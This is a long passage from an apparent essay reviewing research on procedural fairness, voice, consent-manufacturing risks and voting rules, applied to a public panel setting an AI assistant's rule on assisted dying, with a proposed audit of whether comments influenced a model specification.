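The imaginary cases may exaggerate how much losing matters. Winning raised acceptance by an average of 0.39 in those experiments but by 0.21 in the classrooms, where students were deciding about real money. The topic doesn't explain the difference, because winning raised acceptance by more than 0.50 when students only imagined choosing between the charity and the party. Perhaps real losers accept a decision more easily when it was made with classmates they will see again the next day, in which case strangers on a weekend panel might not. But the classroom results don't suggest that procedures win much acceptance, since the average effect of procedure there was only 0.02.

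The total effects are also more reliable than the four separate paths. People rated fairness and acceptance one after the other, and some may have called the process fair because they had already decided to accept the result. Esaiasson and colleagues concede that it is probably too simple to assume that influence runs only from fairness to acceptance.

The effects are differences, so they don't show how many losers accept a decision. A gap of 0.40 could separate winners at 0.95 from losers at 0.55, who lean towards acceptance, or winners at 0.60 from losers at 0.20, who mostly reject the result. An organizer needs to know which group of losers the 38 resemble, and has to ask them.

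In two survey experiments with members of the general public, Arnesen (2017), *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, also found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. Having influence over the decision generally made no difference. In an earlier conference abstract, Arnesen had described a design that crossed these two factors and predicted that both would help. Arnesen concludes that citizens prefer a democracy in which they are minimally involved, but the result doesn't show this, because people may want a say for reasons other than finding the decision easier to accept.

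### A real referendum

In an experiment, the researcher controls the procedure, but the losers usually have little at stake. Marien and Kern (2017), in *The Winner Takes It All*, studied people who had to live with the result. In April 2015, residents of Nekkerspoel, a neighborhood in Mechelen, Belgium, voted on two traffic plans. The city had drafted the first to reduce through traffic. Some residents feared it would restrict their own movements, so the city let them draft an alternative and promised to carry out whichever plan won. About 2,000 of the 7,700 eligible residents voted, and 63% of them chose the residents' plan, almost the same majority as on the assisted-dying panel.

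Marien and Kern surveyed residents before and after the vote, along with people in a similar neighborhood, in the same city, that had no referendum. 1,049 people answered both surveys. The table shows the change in support for local government among voters minus the change in the other neighborhood, adjusted for age.

| Measure of support | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with local policy (1 to 5) | +0.34 | +0.01 |
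| Trust in local authorities (0 to 10) | +0.44 | +0.28 |
| How democratically the city is governed (0 to 10) | +1.18 | +0.11 |

All the winners' increases were statistically significant, and none of the losers' changes were. The referendum therefore opened a winner–loser gap in support without a measurable fall among losers. Esaiasson had found the same pattern after elections. Fewer than 100 losers took part, but the margins of error are small enough to make a large fall unlikely.

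The perceived fairness of the referendum did not explain the rise in support. Winners rated its fairness 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 among everyone else, a group that included non-voters and residents of the other neighborhood as well as losers. This gap fits the Swedish finding that the outcome affects fairness judgments.

The losers' steady support is encouraging, but it may have held because they had voted for the city's own plan and had little reason to blame the city when that plan lost. The 38 are in a different position if they suspect that the company wanted the rule all along. Support in Nekkerspoel had also been lower than in the other neighborhood before the vote, perhaps because of the quarrel over traffic, so some of the rise could be a recovery. The second survey ended three months after the vote, too early to tell whether the losers' support lasted.

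### Fairer than what?

Whether these results are disappointing depends on what an organizer compares them with. In *Process vs. Outcome?*, Werner and Marien (2020) argue for comparing participatory processes with the usual alternative, in which elected representatives decide, rather than with an ideal of how citizens ought to behave. Against that ideal, any winner–loser gap in perceived fairness looks like a failure. In all 12 of their experiments, with a reported total of 5,352 people, participants judged a participatory process fairer than a representative one, even when the outcome went against them.

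Three of the experiments were new and took place in the Netherlands. In one, people watched a short cartoon about a plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in their municipality. Either the local council made the decision alone, or the municipality picked 40 residents at random to discuss the plan and then followed their majority. The other two concerned a choice between police officers and social workers in schools, one with money to spend and one with cuts to make. The appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?* shows that the residents' forum raised losers' fairness ratings by 0.09 in the refugee case, 0.24 when there was money to spend and 0.09 when there were cuts, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

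These experiments most closely resemble the case of the assisted-dying panel, because most people affected by the panel's rule will also be judging a small group of randomly chosen strangers. They suggest that a panel can make a decision look fairer to losers who did not serve on it. But the respondents were picturing their own municipality, where they could also vote the council out.

Esaiasson and colleagues collected the data for the other nine experiments, including the begging survey. The two papers therefore overlap heavily, and an organizer shouldn't count them as 12 experiments on one side and 27 on the other. (The samples in the appendix also add up to more than 5,352 people, so the number of experiments is a safer guide to the strength of the evidence.)

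The papers reach different verdicts partly because they measure different things. Werner and Marien measure perceived fairness, which is the end of path A. Esaiasson and colleagues follow the effect through path B to acceptance, and much of it disappears on the way. The begging survey shows both results in the same people. Taking a loser under a council decision as the baseline, fairness ratings differed as follows:

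| Perceived fairness, begging survey | Council decides | Referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Loser | baseline | +0.20 |
| Winner | +0.33 | +0.39 |

The referendum did better than the council but fell short of the ideal, in which losers rate a procedure as highly as winners do. Compared with the council, it raised ratings by 0.20 among losers, the group an organizer worries about, and by only 0.06 among winners. This reduced the gap between the two groups from 0.33 to 0.19.

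Acceptance hardly changed, however. In this survey, B was 0.47, and Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign that fairness judgments matter more for losers' acceptance than for winners'. A rise of 0.20 in losers' fairness ratings should therefore raise their acceptance by about 0.09. The referendum also had a small negative effect on acceptance, separate from its effect through fairness, which would reduce the gain to about 0.06. That is roughly a third of a point on the seven-point scale, while the outcome made a difference of two and a half points.

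The two findings can both be true because letting people take part makes losers think better of the process but does little to make them accept the decision. Marien and Kern also cite a Swedish case in which elected representatives decided a contested issue, after which losers' support for the political system fell and stayed lower. In Mechelen, where residents decided, losers' support held steady.

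### Support for whoever decides

A fair procedure might increase support for the institution more than acceptance of the decision. In *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, Magalhães and Abril followed the Swedish model but asked about satisfaction with the city council and willingness to vote for the mayor. In 2017, they had 939 people in Portugal imagine a mayor choosing between restoring neglected historic buildings and making municipal buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility. Respondents read about either a fair or an unfair process, in which, for instance, the mayor either published all the documents before deciding or released them afterwards to anyone who asked.

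Here the procedure mattered more than the outcome. When the researchers varied whether citizens could speak, procedure had a total effect of 0.42 on satisfaction, against 0.20 for the outcome. The figures were 0.37 and 0.19 when they varied the mayor's neutrality, and 0.48 and 0.20 when they varied transparency. (These are standardized, so they aren't directly comparable with the Swedish effects.)

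The design of Magalhães and Abril's study made an effect of procedure fairly easy to find. Both projects were good for the city, so the losing side lost little. Some of the unfair procedures were blatantly unfair, such as a mayor consulting only allies from the same party. Respondents were also asked to judge the council on the information they had just read, which was mostly about procedure. In Mechelen, residents had years of experience with their local authorities to draw on, and the perceived fairness of one referendum did not explain changes in support. The Portuguese result makes it plausible that fair procedures build goodwill even where they don't increase acceptance of a decision. Esaiasson and colleagues also allow for this, since they limit their conclusion to the acceptance of specific policy decisions.

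### What carries over to a model specification

The study of content moderation by Pan and colleagues comes closest to a company making rules for its users. They showed 93 American Facebook users contested posts and told them whether each had stayed up or come down and who had supposedly decided: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. They then measured how legitimate the decision-maker seemed, on a scale spanning 20 points. Decision-makers scored about 7.4 points higher when users strongly agreed with the decision than when they strongly disagreed. The largest difference between decision-makers was 1.8 points, between the experts and the algorithm.

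That comparison somewhat inflates the effect of the outcome relative to that of the decision-maker. It sets the difference between the two extremes of opinion against a single change of decision-maker, and one of the five questions asked whether the user was satisfied with how the decision-maker had handled that post. Even so, the pattern resembles the Swedish one and suggests that people react to companies' decisions much as they do to governments'. A better decision-maker also made no more difference to users who disagreed with a decision than to users who agreed with it.

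Experts scored 1.7 points higher for legitimacy than juries of users, which Pan and colleagues had expected to score highest. About 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% thought nobody would vet the jurors properly. In Sweden, by contrast, people generally judged a direct vote fairer than a decision by experts. One likely reason is that people can vote in a referendum themselves but have to leave a jury's decision to strangers. To everyone outside it, a panel of 100 is also a group of strangers, so its organizer shouldn't assume the public will prefer it to experts. Some people will want to know how the organizer chose the members and what those members learned before voting.

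The Swedish effects probably carry over in direction, though their size may differ. No experiment here compared a panel with a company's own staff deciding what a model should do. Unlike a company, a Swedish municipality is an established authority whose leaders citizens can vote out of office. *Does Multilevel Government Increase Legitimacy?*, a survey of 1,855 Norwegians about closing a local school or college, found that people's acceptance of a decision depended on which level of government they wanted to have authority. A well-run panel may therefore do little to win over those of the 38 who deny the company's right to decide. But *Scaling Up* (Germann et al., 2022) found that participatory processes gain legitimacy mainly among people with low political trust. If distrust of AI companies works in the same way, a company could gain more from a panel than a Swedish council gains from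 a referendum.

However, the stakes may reduce how much acceptance a fair procedure can win. Many people see assisted dying as a matter of right and wrong, and the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues argue that such people give little weight to whether a procedure was fair.

In Mechelen, the city had also promised in advance to follow the outcome, and it introduced the new traffic plan within weeks. Marien and Kern warn that the results might have been different if it hadn't. A company that keeps a veto, as OpenAI did in 2025, can turn the winners of a vote into losers, and the Mechelen result doesn't show how they would react.

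A company also needs the 38 to keep taking part more than it needs them to comply. Continued participation is closer to support for an institution than to acceptance of a decision, so the Portuguese and Belgian studies are at least as relevant as the Swedish ones. Their findings differ on what fairness contributes.

Finally, most of these experiments compared reactions to the same outcomes under different procedures, but in practice a new procedure can also change the outcome. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the constitution that members of the public wrote for Anthropic in 2023 overlapped with the company's own by only about 50%. Changing who decided changed many of the rules, and therefore who lost. If a panel chooses rules that suit more people than the staff's rules would have, some people who would have lost now win. On the Swedish figures, winning instead of losing raises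 a person's acceptance several times as much as a better procedure does for someone who still loses.

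## Giving participants a voice and showing that it counted

Before the panel votes on the rule about assisted dying, its organizer has to decide who may speak about it, in what form, and how much influence their words will have. Voice is the chance to state one's view to the people deciding, whether or not it affects the result. People usually judge a decision fairer when they have had a voice in it, and in some experiments they do so even when they could not have changed the result. A company might therefore win approval by listening to people and then doing what it had already planned. An organizer who wants outsiders to trust the process needs a way to show that this didn't happen.

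### Who speaks, how, and with what influence

The organizer could hear only the 100 panelists, or could also invite comments from users, disability organizations and anyone else the rule affects. Participants could write freely in a comment box, choose between two versions of the rule, discuss it with one another, or talk to an AI interviewer like the one Fulay and colleagues tested. Free comments can raise problems that nobody at the company had thought of, but they can also make it harder for people to find out that they lost. Someone who chose version A and got version B knows at once, whereas someone who wrote three paragraphs may struggle to tell whether the final text reflects them.

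Participants' influence can range from none to a binding vote. In between, a company can promise to read every comment, to answer every comment, or to put the most popular changes to the panel. It should say which it is promising before anyone comments, because people judge a procedure by different standards once they know the result. MacCoun describes research by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people chose the procedure they expected to get them the best outcome, but afterwards judged it by how well they had been treated. Someone who spends an evening writing a comment probably hopes to change the rule, even if a courteous reply later turns out to be some consolation.

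How much people value voice also depends on the setting. In laboratory studies that MacCoun reviews, voice made less difference when people already knew whether they could trust the authority, and lacking a voice bothered people less when nobody drew attention to it. Voice matters more to people who dislike large differences in power, an attitude more common in the United States and Germany than in China or Mexico. The same consultation may therefore not have the same effect on a company's users in all four countries.

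### The voice effect

In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its crowded courts by sending smaller car accident claims to arbitration, a short, informal hearing whose result neither side had to accept. The share of these cases that the two sides settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. Officials had expected fewer trials, but few of these cases had ever gone to trial. The hearings let both sides tell their story, which private settlements did not. MacCoun, who helped evaluate the program, reports that plaintiffs and defendants both rated telling their side as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

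Fair hearings also seem to affect what losers do. In a study of federal courts in nine states, litigants could reject an arbitrator's award and demand a trial. Their decision to accept was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure had been (a standardized coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). This evidence is unusual because the litigants made a real choice with money at stake. However, people who were already inclined to accept may have rated the hearing as fairer.

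Litigants can at least hope to persuade the arbitrator. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested what happens when people have no such hope. They told students that an experimenter would set their workload for a task, and assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- **No voice.** The students had no opportunity to say what a reasonable workload would be.
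- **Voice before the decision.** The experimenter described a demanding schedule as tentative, asked for the students' views, and then announced a schedule closer to what they wanted.
- **Voice after the decision.** The experimenter announced the schedule, said it was final, invited comments anyway, and then calmly repeated the original decision.

Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, though they had also just seen the experimenter make a concession. More surprisingly, students who spoke after the decision rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke. They also felt they had more control, although the experimenter had told them they had none.

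The students may have valued being asked because it showed respect, as Lind and Tyler's account of fairness predicts. Or being asked may have given them an illusion of influence that persisted even though they were plainly told they had none. The increase in perceived control is some evidence of an illusion, a possibility that worried Lind and his colleagues. They reasoned that if voice makes a procedure seem fairer even when an authority admits it will have no effect, it is even more likely to do so when the authority hides this.

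### Discussion compared with a vote

An organizer can give people a discussion, a vote or both. *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs* (Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam, 2012) separated the effects of the two among 215 students in 12 Swedish high school classes. These classes probably also supplied data for the nine classroom experiments already described, in which students chose between charity and a party, so the results are not fully independent evidence.

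In half of the classes the students decided by secret ballot, and in the other half the teacher decided. Half of each set first discussed the choice for about 20 minutes, with an experimenter making sure that everyone had a chance to speak. Afterwards the students rated how fair the decision-making had been:

| How the class decided | Students | Average fairness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, then a vote | 54 | 5.9 |
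| Vote without discussion | 42 | 6.0 |
| Discussion, then the teacher decided | 68 | 4.8 |
| Teacher decided without discussion | 50 | 3.6 |

Voting made the larger difference, and discussing the question before voting added nothing. Discussion did help when the teacher decided, which is the case most like a company that listens to the public and then decides for itself. The gain was about 0.8 points after adjusting for differences between the classes. This result is not very reliable because there were only three classes for each procedure, and it fell just short of significance in one of the researchers' statistical checks. Five of the six teachers chose what most of their students wanted, so the experiment shows little about how students react when a teacher listens to them and then overrules them.

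The researchers also asked students how much they felt they could influence the decision. This feeling accounted for almost all of the gain in perceived fairness from discussion, but less than half of the gain from voting. If that is right, students who talked to their teacher thought the process was fairer because they believed the teacher might listen, not simply because they had expressed themselves. In most classes, the teacher's choice gave them no reason to doubt that belief. A company that invites comments also relies on people believing it might listen.

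Persson and colleagues found no support for the claim, often made by deliberative theorists, that discussion makes a procedure more legitimate by leading to better decisions. However, they measured quality by asking students what they thought of the decision, and a student who wanted the party might have rated it poorly however good the debate was. The results suggest that an organizer shouldn't count on debate to make a vote seem fairer to voters. They don't show that the assisted-dying panel should skip its weekend of debate. Members may need it to understand the question, and a 20-minute discussion of how to spend a small sum is a poor comparison for hearing from doctors and disability campaigners.

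### When voice backfires

If an authority asks for people's preferences and then disregards them, its decision can lose more legitimacy than if it had consulted nobody. Psychologists call this the frustration effect. Seyd, Cichocka and Panayiotou (2022), in *Decision responsiveness and the legitimacy of public agencies*, trace the term to a 1977 paper by Robert Folger, one of the first psychologists to study voice, which used a game about dividing money.

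*A Fair Process Matters* (Hirschl and Hudson, 2024) cites two later works with similar conclusions. In 1985 Ronald Cohen argued that participation with no effect on a decision can frustrate people and reduce the decision's legitimacy. In 2008 Stacy Ulbig found in survey data that people who thought they had a strong voice that was ignored trusted the political system less than people who thought they had little voice but that it was heeded. This suggests that influence matters more than opportunities to speak. It doesn't establish that voice without influence is worse than having neither, because the two groups differed in both respects.

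Seyd and colleagues did not find the effect in an experiment with 401 British participants. Participants read a news story about a local council deciding whether to allow a mobile phone mast that most residents opposed. In some versions the council held meetings to hear residents' views, while in others it held none and a radio phone-in revealed what people thought. The council then either followed the majority or went against it. Participants rated the council on a ten-point scale that combined the legitimacy of the decision, trust in the council, and whether local people should accept the result. Following the majority raised the rating by just over one point. When the council went against the majority, its rating was no lower if it had held meetings.

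This is weaker evidence against the frustration effect than it looks, because none of the participants had been to a meeting and 84% favored phone masts. When the imaginary council ignored its residents and approved the mast, most participants were reading about a result they preferred. Seyd and colleagues themselves suggest that frustration may arise mainly when people have something to gain or lose.

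The experiment is more informative about people who have been outvoted. Consultation raised the council's rating among participants who disliked its decision and made no real difference among those who liked it. Given their views on masts, most of those who disliked the decision must have read that the council rejected the mast, as the local majority wanted. They resembled the 38 panelists, who were outvoted by a majority that the company heeded. Knowing that the authority asked before it decided seems to help people in that position. The risk of frustration is probably greater for someone whose side won the consultation and then lost to the company's veto.

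### Drafting a constitution, with and without the public

The closest parallel to drafting a model specification is drafting a national constitution. Both are long documents that set general rules for situations nobody can list in advance. In both cases, the drafters publish a version, invite comments and revise it, and most of the people affected only hear about the process from others. Hirschl and Hudson started from the puzzle that almost everyone involved in making constitutions now regards public participation as essential to their legitimacy, yet public comments rarely change much of the text.

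Evidence from real constitutions is mixed. In Uganda, the political scientist Devra Moehler found that people who took part in making the constitution did not see it as more legitimate. In Tunisia, people who participated were more likely to support the 2014 constitution, but "participation" included following the news, and only 5 or 6% had attended a meeting or tried to influence the text. People who already liked the process may also have been more willing to take part. Hirschl and Hudson therefore ran two experiments in which they controlled who took part and what resulted from it. In both, they asked people to imagine that their country was writing a new constitution, showed them a draft, and later contacted them again with a revised version.

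#### Five articles

The first experiment began with 3,425 people in Australia, Ireland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and 1,150 of them completed the second survey. Participants read five short articles, on the right to life, free expression, approval of taxes, term limits for legislators, and the powers of an ombudsperson. The drafts were deliberately vague, and the revisions favored one side of each issue. For instance, the draft article on the right to life said only that everyone has that right, and the revision either prohibited or permitted abortion.

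Everyone could write a comment, and 85% did. Three of the five groups also had to state their preferred outcome for each article. Hirschl and Hudson then decided whether these people would win or lose. The table shows how each group's support for the constitution differed from the control group's, in units of roughly one standard deviation.

| Group | Revisions they saw | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|
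| Voted and won | All five as they wanted | −0.11 |
| Voted and lost | All five against their wishes | −0.08 |
| Voted, with mixed results | Chosen at random | −0.18 |
| Read that the process was fair | Chosen at random | −0.16 |

The control group also saw random revisions, but did not vote on the articles or read about the process. Only the difference for the group with mixed results approached statistical significance, at the 10% level. People who got everything they had voted for were no more supportive than people who got none of it, and were slightly less likely than the control group to say that the constitution included their views, perhaps because some had forgotten how they voted.

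The differences between the three groups that voted are small enough to be chance, so there is no good evidence that mixed outcomes are worse than losing every time. Hirschl and Hudson suggest that winning on two articles makes the losses on the other three more noticeable, and they ask readers to take the finding seriously because real politics usually gives people a mixture of wins and losses. A consultation on a model specification would do the same, since someone might get the rule they wanted on political content and lose on assisted dying.

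The experiment also doesn't compare having a voice with having none, since the control group had a comment box too. It shows that adding a vote on each article did not increase people's support, whether or not the vote appeared to count.

#### A whole constitution

The second experiment came closer to a real consultation. It began with 2,552 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, of whom 1,299 completed the second survey. Participants read a full draft constitution of nearly 8,000 words, Iceland's 2011 draft with the national references removed. Three weeks later they saw a revised version with 494 mostly minor changes. Everyone saw the same revisions, and none was based on what participants had written.

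One group commented on the first draft. A second group read a description of a fair process before seeing the revision. A third did both, and a control group did neither. According to the description, tens of thousands of people had written in, staff had analyzed their suggestions and compiled reports, and the drafters had considered these carefully and referred to them in their deliberations. A table listed the ten most common themes, such as fair taxation and environmental protection. The description did not mention any change to the text as a result.

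Commenting had no overall effect on support for the constitution. Reading the description raised support by 0.25 on the combined scale and by 0.56 points on a 1-to-10 rating. It also made people more likely to agree that the constitution must be upheld in all circumstances. Hirschl and Hudson conclude that the appearance of a fair process connects participation with support more than taking part does.

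The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the headline result suggests. The gain comes from an analysis of 467 people, apparently those who spent at least ten minutes on the second survey. Excluding people who rushed makes sense, because they may not have read the description. But the description itself took time to read, so the ten-minute minimum may have selected different kinds of people in each group. In the results for each country, which cover nearly everyone, the description raised support by 0.18 in the United Kingdom and 0.21 in Canada and slightly lowered it in the United States and Australia. None of these effects was significant at the 5% level, and their average, weighted by the number of respondents, is only about 0.06. The same description also had no positive effect in the experiment with five articles.

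The people who both commented and read the description are especially relevant to an organizer because they resemble active participants in a real consultation. Their support was only 0.04 higher than the control group's, a difference indistinguishable from zero. They may have been less persuaded because they could check the revised text for their own suggestions, but a single result can't establish that.

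Commenting lowered support by 0.25 among Americans but raised it by 0.38 among Canadians, although the Canadian result came from 130 people and was significant only at the 10% level. Hirschl and Hudson don't know why the effects differed, but suggest that commenting may have made Americans read the text more closely, or that the disputed 2020 election had made them cynical. Americans who commented and read the description were about as supportive as the control group, so the description may have offset the drop.

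An AI company's comment form probably won't, by itself, make the people who fill it in more attached to the result. A credible account of how the company handled the comments might increase support among the far larger number of people who only hear about the process. But even that effect may not carry over easily to AI companies, because the imaginary constitution came from an elected assembly and would go to a binding referendum, while a model specification comes from a company that can approve its own text.

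Rules can also gain support without public participation. Hirschl and Hudson point out that Japan's constitution of 1946 and Germany's of 1949 were written with heavy foreign involvement and no public participation, and both now have wide support. South Africa consulted its public extensively in the 1990s, and support for its constitution has survived several political crises. People may come to accept rules because the rules have worked well for decades, but a company that revises its specification every few months can't wait that long.

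### Can a company manufacture consent?

If describing a fair process can raise support for a text that ignores everyone's comments, a company has little reason to act on those comments. It could run a consultation, publish a table of popular themes, thank the public and release the specification it had already written. The 38 would feel heard and might complain less.

MacCoun warns about this manipulation under the Marxist heading of "false consciousness", and notes that the appearance of fair procedure is easy for an authority to provide. Cohen first raised the problem in writing about workplaces, where employers and employees have conflicting interests and employers can use limited participation to win loyalty. The psychologist Craig Haney made a similar argument about American law in an essay called "Let Them Eat Due Process". The sociologist Erving Goffman had earlier described a comparable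 practice among con artists, who "cool the mark out" by helping the victim accept the loss and go home quietly.

Authorities sometimes use procedure in this way. In one case that MacCoun describes, the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that his client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

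One reply is that the woman in the empty courtroom got something she wanted. Many people, like the New Jersey litigants, value being heard for its own sake, and an authority doesn't deceive them by listening. This reply works when people know how much influence they have. It doesn't excuse an authority that lets them believe they have more, and the experiments suggest that many do believe it. The students who spoke after a final decision felt they had more control than they did, and perceived influence accounted for nearly all the benefit of discussion in the Swedish classrooms.

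Another reply is that people aren't easily fooled. In experiments, they readily criticize bad procedures, and fair treatment has less effect on people who feel little attachment to the wider group, such as members of ethnic minorities who don't identify with the country as a whole. Hirschl and Hudson's results partly support this reply, since their description had little effect on people who had commented themselves. But people who only read about a consultation are less protected from being fooled, and most of an AI company's users are in that position.

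Tyler has defended the research by saying that it explains why people defer to authorities and does not address whether they should. That is reasonable for a psychologist, but an organizer who uses the research to increase acceptance has already decided that people should defer.

MacCoun argues that researchers can detect manipulation without a theory of justice by comparing what people believe about a procedure with how the authority really reached its decision. He also wants researchers to study citizens less and authorities more, including how authorities choose procedures and describe them to the public. For a model specification, researchers would check whether participants' comments changed the text.

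### An audit of influence

An outsider could carry out that check if the company kept the right records. MacCoun doesn't set out a method, but one could work like this:

1. Before inviting comments, the company publishes the draft and says which parts are open to change. It also deposits a list of the changes it already plans to make with someone outside the company.
2. It publishes every request, with names removed, and says how many people made it.
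3. After revising the text, it marks each request as adopted, partly adopted, already planned or refused. It points to the words that changed, and gives a reason for each refusal.
4. The auditor checks a random sample of these entries against the two drafts, then compares adoption rates between groups of participants.

Without the sealed list, a company could claim credit for changes it would have made anyway. OpenAI did part of the third step in 2025, when it published its reasons for not adopting two popular requests.

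To find out whether comments affected a draft, an auditor has to trace each request to a particular change, because the number of changes can mislead. The comments had no effect in Hirschl and Hudson's second experiment, but an auditor who only counted changes would have found 494 differences between the two drafts and might have concluded that the drafters were very responsive.

The comparison between groups shows whose voice counted. It is usually better to group people by what they wanted than by age or race, partly because this requires less personal data and partly because the aim is to find out how the outvoted group fared. The company should also record how much each request would have changed. Suppose that supporters and opponents of the assisted-dying rule submit 200 requests between them. Some ask for a small change, such as adding a crisis line to the assistant's answers, while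 others would reverse or greatly extend the rule. The results might look like this:

| Invented example | Small changes adopted | Large changes adopted | All requests adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the rule | 35 of 100 (35%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
| Opponents of the rule | 7 of 20 (35%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

The company treated similar requests alike, and the opponents did worse overall because they asked for bigger changes. A reader who saw only the last column might think the company had favored the supporters. If it had adopted 35% of the supporters' small requests and none of the opponents', the auditor would have good reason to suspect that it had listened only to the supporters. The auditor should publish the overall rates as well, because the opponents did get less of what they asked for.

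A company could try to game the audit by accepting trivial requests, classifying difficult ones as outside the scope of the consultation, or giving vague reasons for refusal. Checking a random sample would catch some of this. Changing the text also may not change the model's behavior, so the auditor should ask the assistant the same questions before and after the change.

The company may lose some support by publishing all of this, because people will be able to look up their own requests and see which ones failed. Hirschl and Hudson suspect that consultations on a few specific articles are riskier because participants can easily see where the drafters ignored them. Their evidence is weak, but a cautious company might cite it as a reason to keep its records vague. It would then be relying on nobody checking, and a journalist or a former employee could. The audit's figures won't show how much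 influence the outvoted group should have had, but its members could use them to argue about that from the same facts as the company.

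## Choosing a decision rule that leaves fewer or milder losses

The assisted-dying panel used a simple majority, so 62 votes were enough to pass the rule over 38 objections. With the same 100 people and the same opinions, another decision rule could have produced a different result and different losers:

| Decision rule | What happens to the assisted-dying rule | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | It passes | The 38 who voted against it |
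| Two-thirds majority | It fails | The 62 who voted for it |
| Cross-group consensus | The organizer probably drops it as too divisive | The 62, and anyone who wanted a clear answer |
| Mediated statement | A compromise text replaces it | People on both sides, though perhaps by less |
| User choice | Each user turns it on or off | People who worry about its effect on others |

If a group has to pick one side of a yes-or-no question, no rule leaves fewer losers than a simple majority, because it picks the side with more people. But majority rule doesn't account for how much each person loses or whether the losers all belong to the same group. Most alternatives allow more losers in return for milder or more evenly spread losses.

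### The case for social choice theory

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should use it when people disagree about how a model should behave. They expect it to produce fairer systems, more accurate answers to factual questions and broader buy-in, which is close to losers' consent. They did not test whether buy-in would increase, and the Swedish experiments suggest that a better procedure increases acceptance only a little.

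Their case is stronger on another point, which is that developers who combine people's judgments are already using a voting rule, even if they never chose one. Some standard ways of training on human feedback implicitly use the Borda count, which gives an option a point for every option that a voter ranks below it. The choice of rule can determine who wins. In one of the paper's examples, 23 voters rank three options:

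| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which compares options head to head and discards the narrowest result when the results conflict, picks B. In the head-to-head contests, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Whichever option wins, most voters preferred a particular alternative to it, so a majority can lose when there are three or more options.

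How an organizer words the options can also change the result. Suppose the panel chooses among two similar versions of the assisted-dying rule and no rule, and the option with the most first choices wins. If the 62 supporters split evenly between the two versions, each version gets 31 votes and the 38 opponents win. Conitzer and colleagues call such near-duplicates clones and expect them to be common when people choose between chatbot responses. Some voting rules, called independent of clones, prevent near-duplicates from changing the result in this way.

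An organizer who wants to avoid severe losses might ask people how strongly they feel and average the answers, but this rewards exaggeration. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so honest ratings would average 5. The third person can pull the average down to 4, closer to what they want, by giving it a 0. Using the median removes this incentive because it is 6 either way. But then someone deeply upset by the response affects the result no more than someone who mildly dislikes it.

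### Majorities and supermajorities

Vittori, Rojon and Pilet (2024), in *Beyond parliamentarism*, provide some evidence on how losers see a majority vote. They asked 5,008 Italians to imagine that Italy was introducing an inheritance tax, varied who had made the decision, and asked how acceptable this way of deciding was. Opponents of the tax rated a referendum about as highly as supporters rated a decision by Parliament. In a second scenario, about legalizing soft drugs, losers rated a referendum above a decision by Parliament or by a government of experts.

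The tax result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers identified opponents from an earlier question about property tax and counted neutral people among them. Without the neutral people, opponents who read about a referendum were clearly less satisfied than supporters who read about Parliament. Whether respondents liked the policy still mattered most. Hearing from experts first made a decision by Parliament more acceptable to losers, but did not clearly do the same for a referendum. Because both the voters and the members of Parliament decided by majority, the study can't show whether losers accept a result of 67% more readily than one of 51%.

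A supermajority rule limits how many people can lose when a proposal passes. With a two-thirds threshold, at most a third of voters end up with a new rule they opposed. But if the proposal fails, nearly two-thirds can be on the losing side, so the threshold favors whatever happens without a new rule. In a legislature, this is usually the existing law. For an AI assistant, it may be a rule company staff wrote, or a behavior that training produced and nobody chose. The organizer should therefore tell voters what the assistant will do if no proposal reaches the threshold.

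The best reason for a supermajority is that wrongly adopting a rule is worse than wrongly rejecting it. Opponents of the assisted-dying rule could argue that a bad conversation might lead to a death, while someone the AI refuses can still ask a doctor. Supporters could reply that some dying people have nobody else to ask. A panel that adopts a two-thirds threshold partly sides with the opponents before anyone votes.

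### Consensus across groups

A consensus rule looks for proposals with support in every group, including small ones. Polis, the platform from Anthropic's 2023 exercise, looks for them by scoring each statement across its opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the official definition, says that the score is the product of the groups' agreement rates:

The score is *p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ*, where *k* is the number of groups and *pᵢ = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)* for group *i*.

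The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from counting for too much, and set the rate to one half for a group that has not voted. They make almost no difference in large groups, so the following example omits them. It has 200 participants, 70% in one group and 30% in the other. If a statement passes, everyone who does not agree with it counts as a loser.

| | Statement X | Statement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the larger group (140 people) | 90% | 65% |
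| Agreement in the smaller group (60 people) | 20% | 60% |
| Agreement overall | 69% | 63.5% |
| Consensus score | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39 |
| Losers in the larger group | 14 | 49 |
| Losers in the smaller group | 48 | 24 |
| All losers | 62 | 73 |

Majority rule ranks X first, and the consensus score ranks Y first. Choosing Y leaves 11 more losers overall but halves the number of losers in the smaller group. Under X, four-fifths of that group would have to live with a rule they did not support and could reasonably conclude that the larger group had imposed it.

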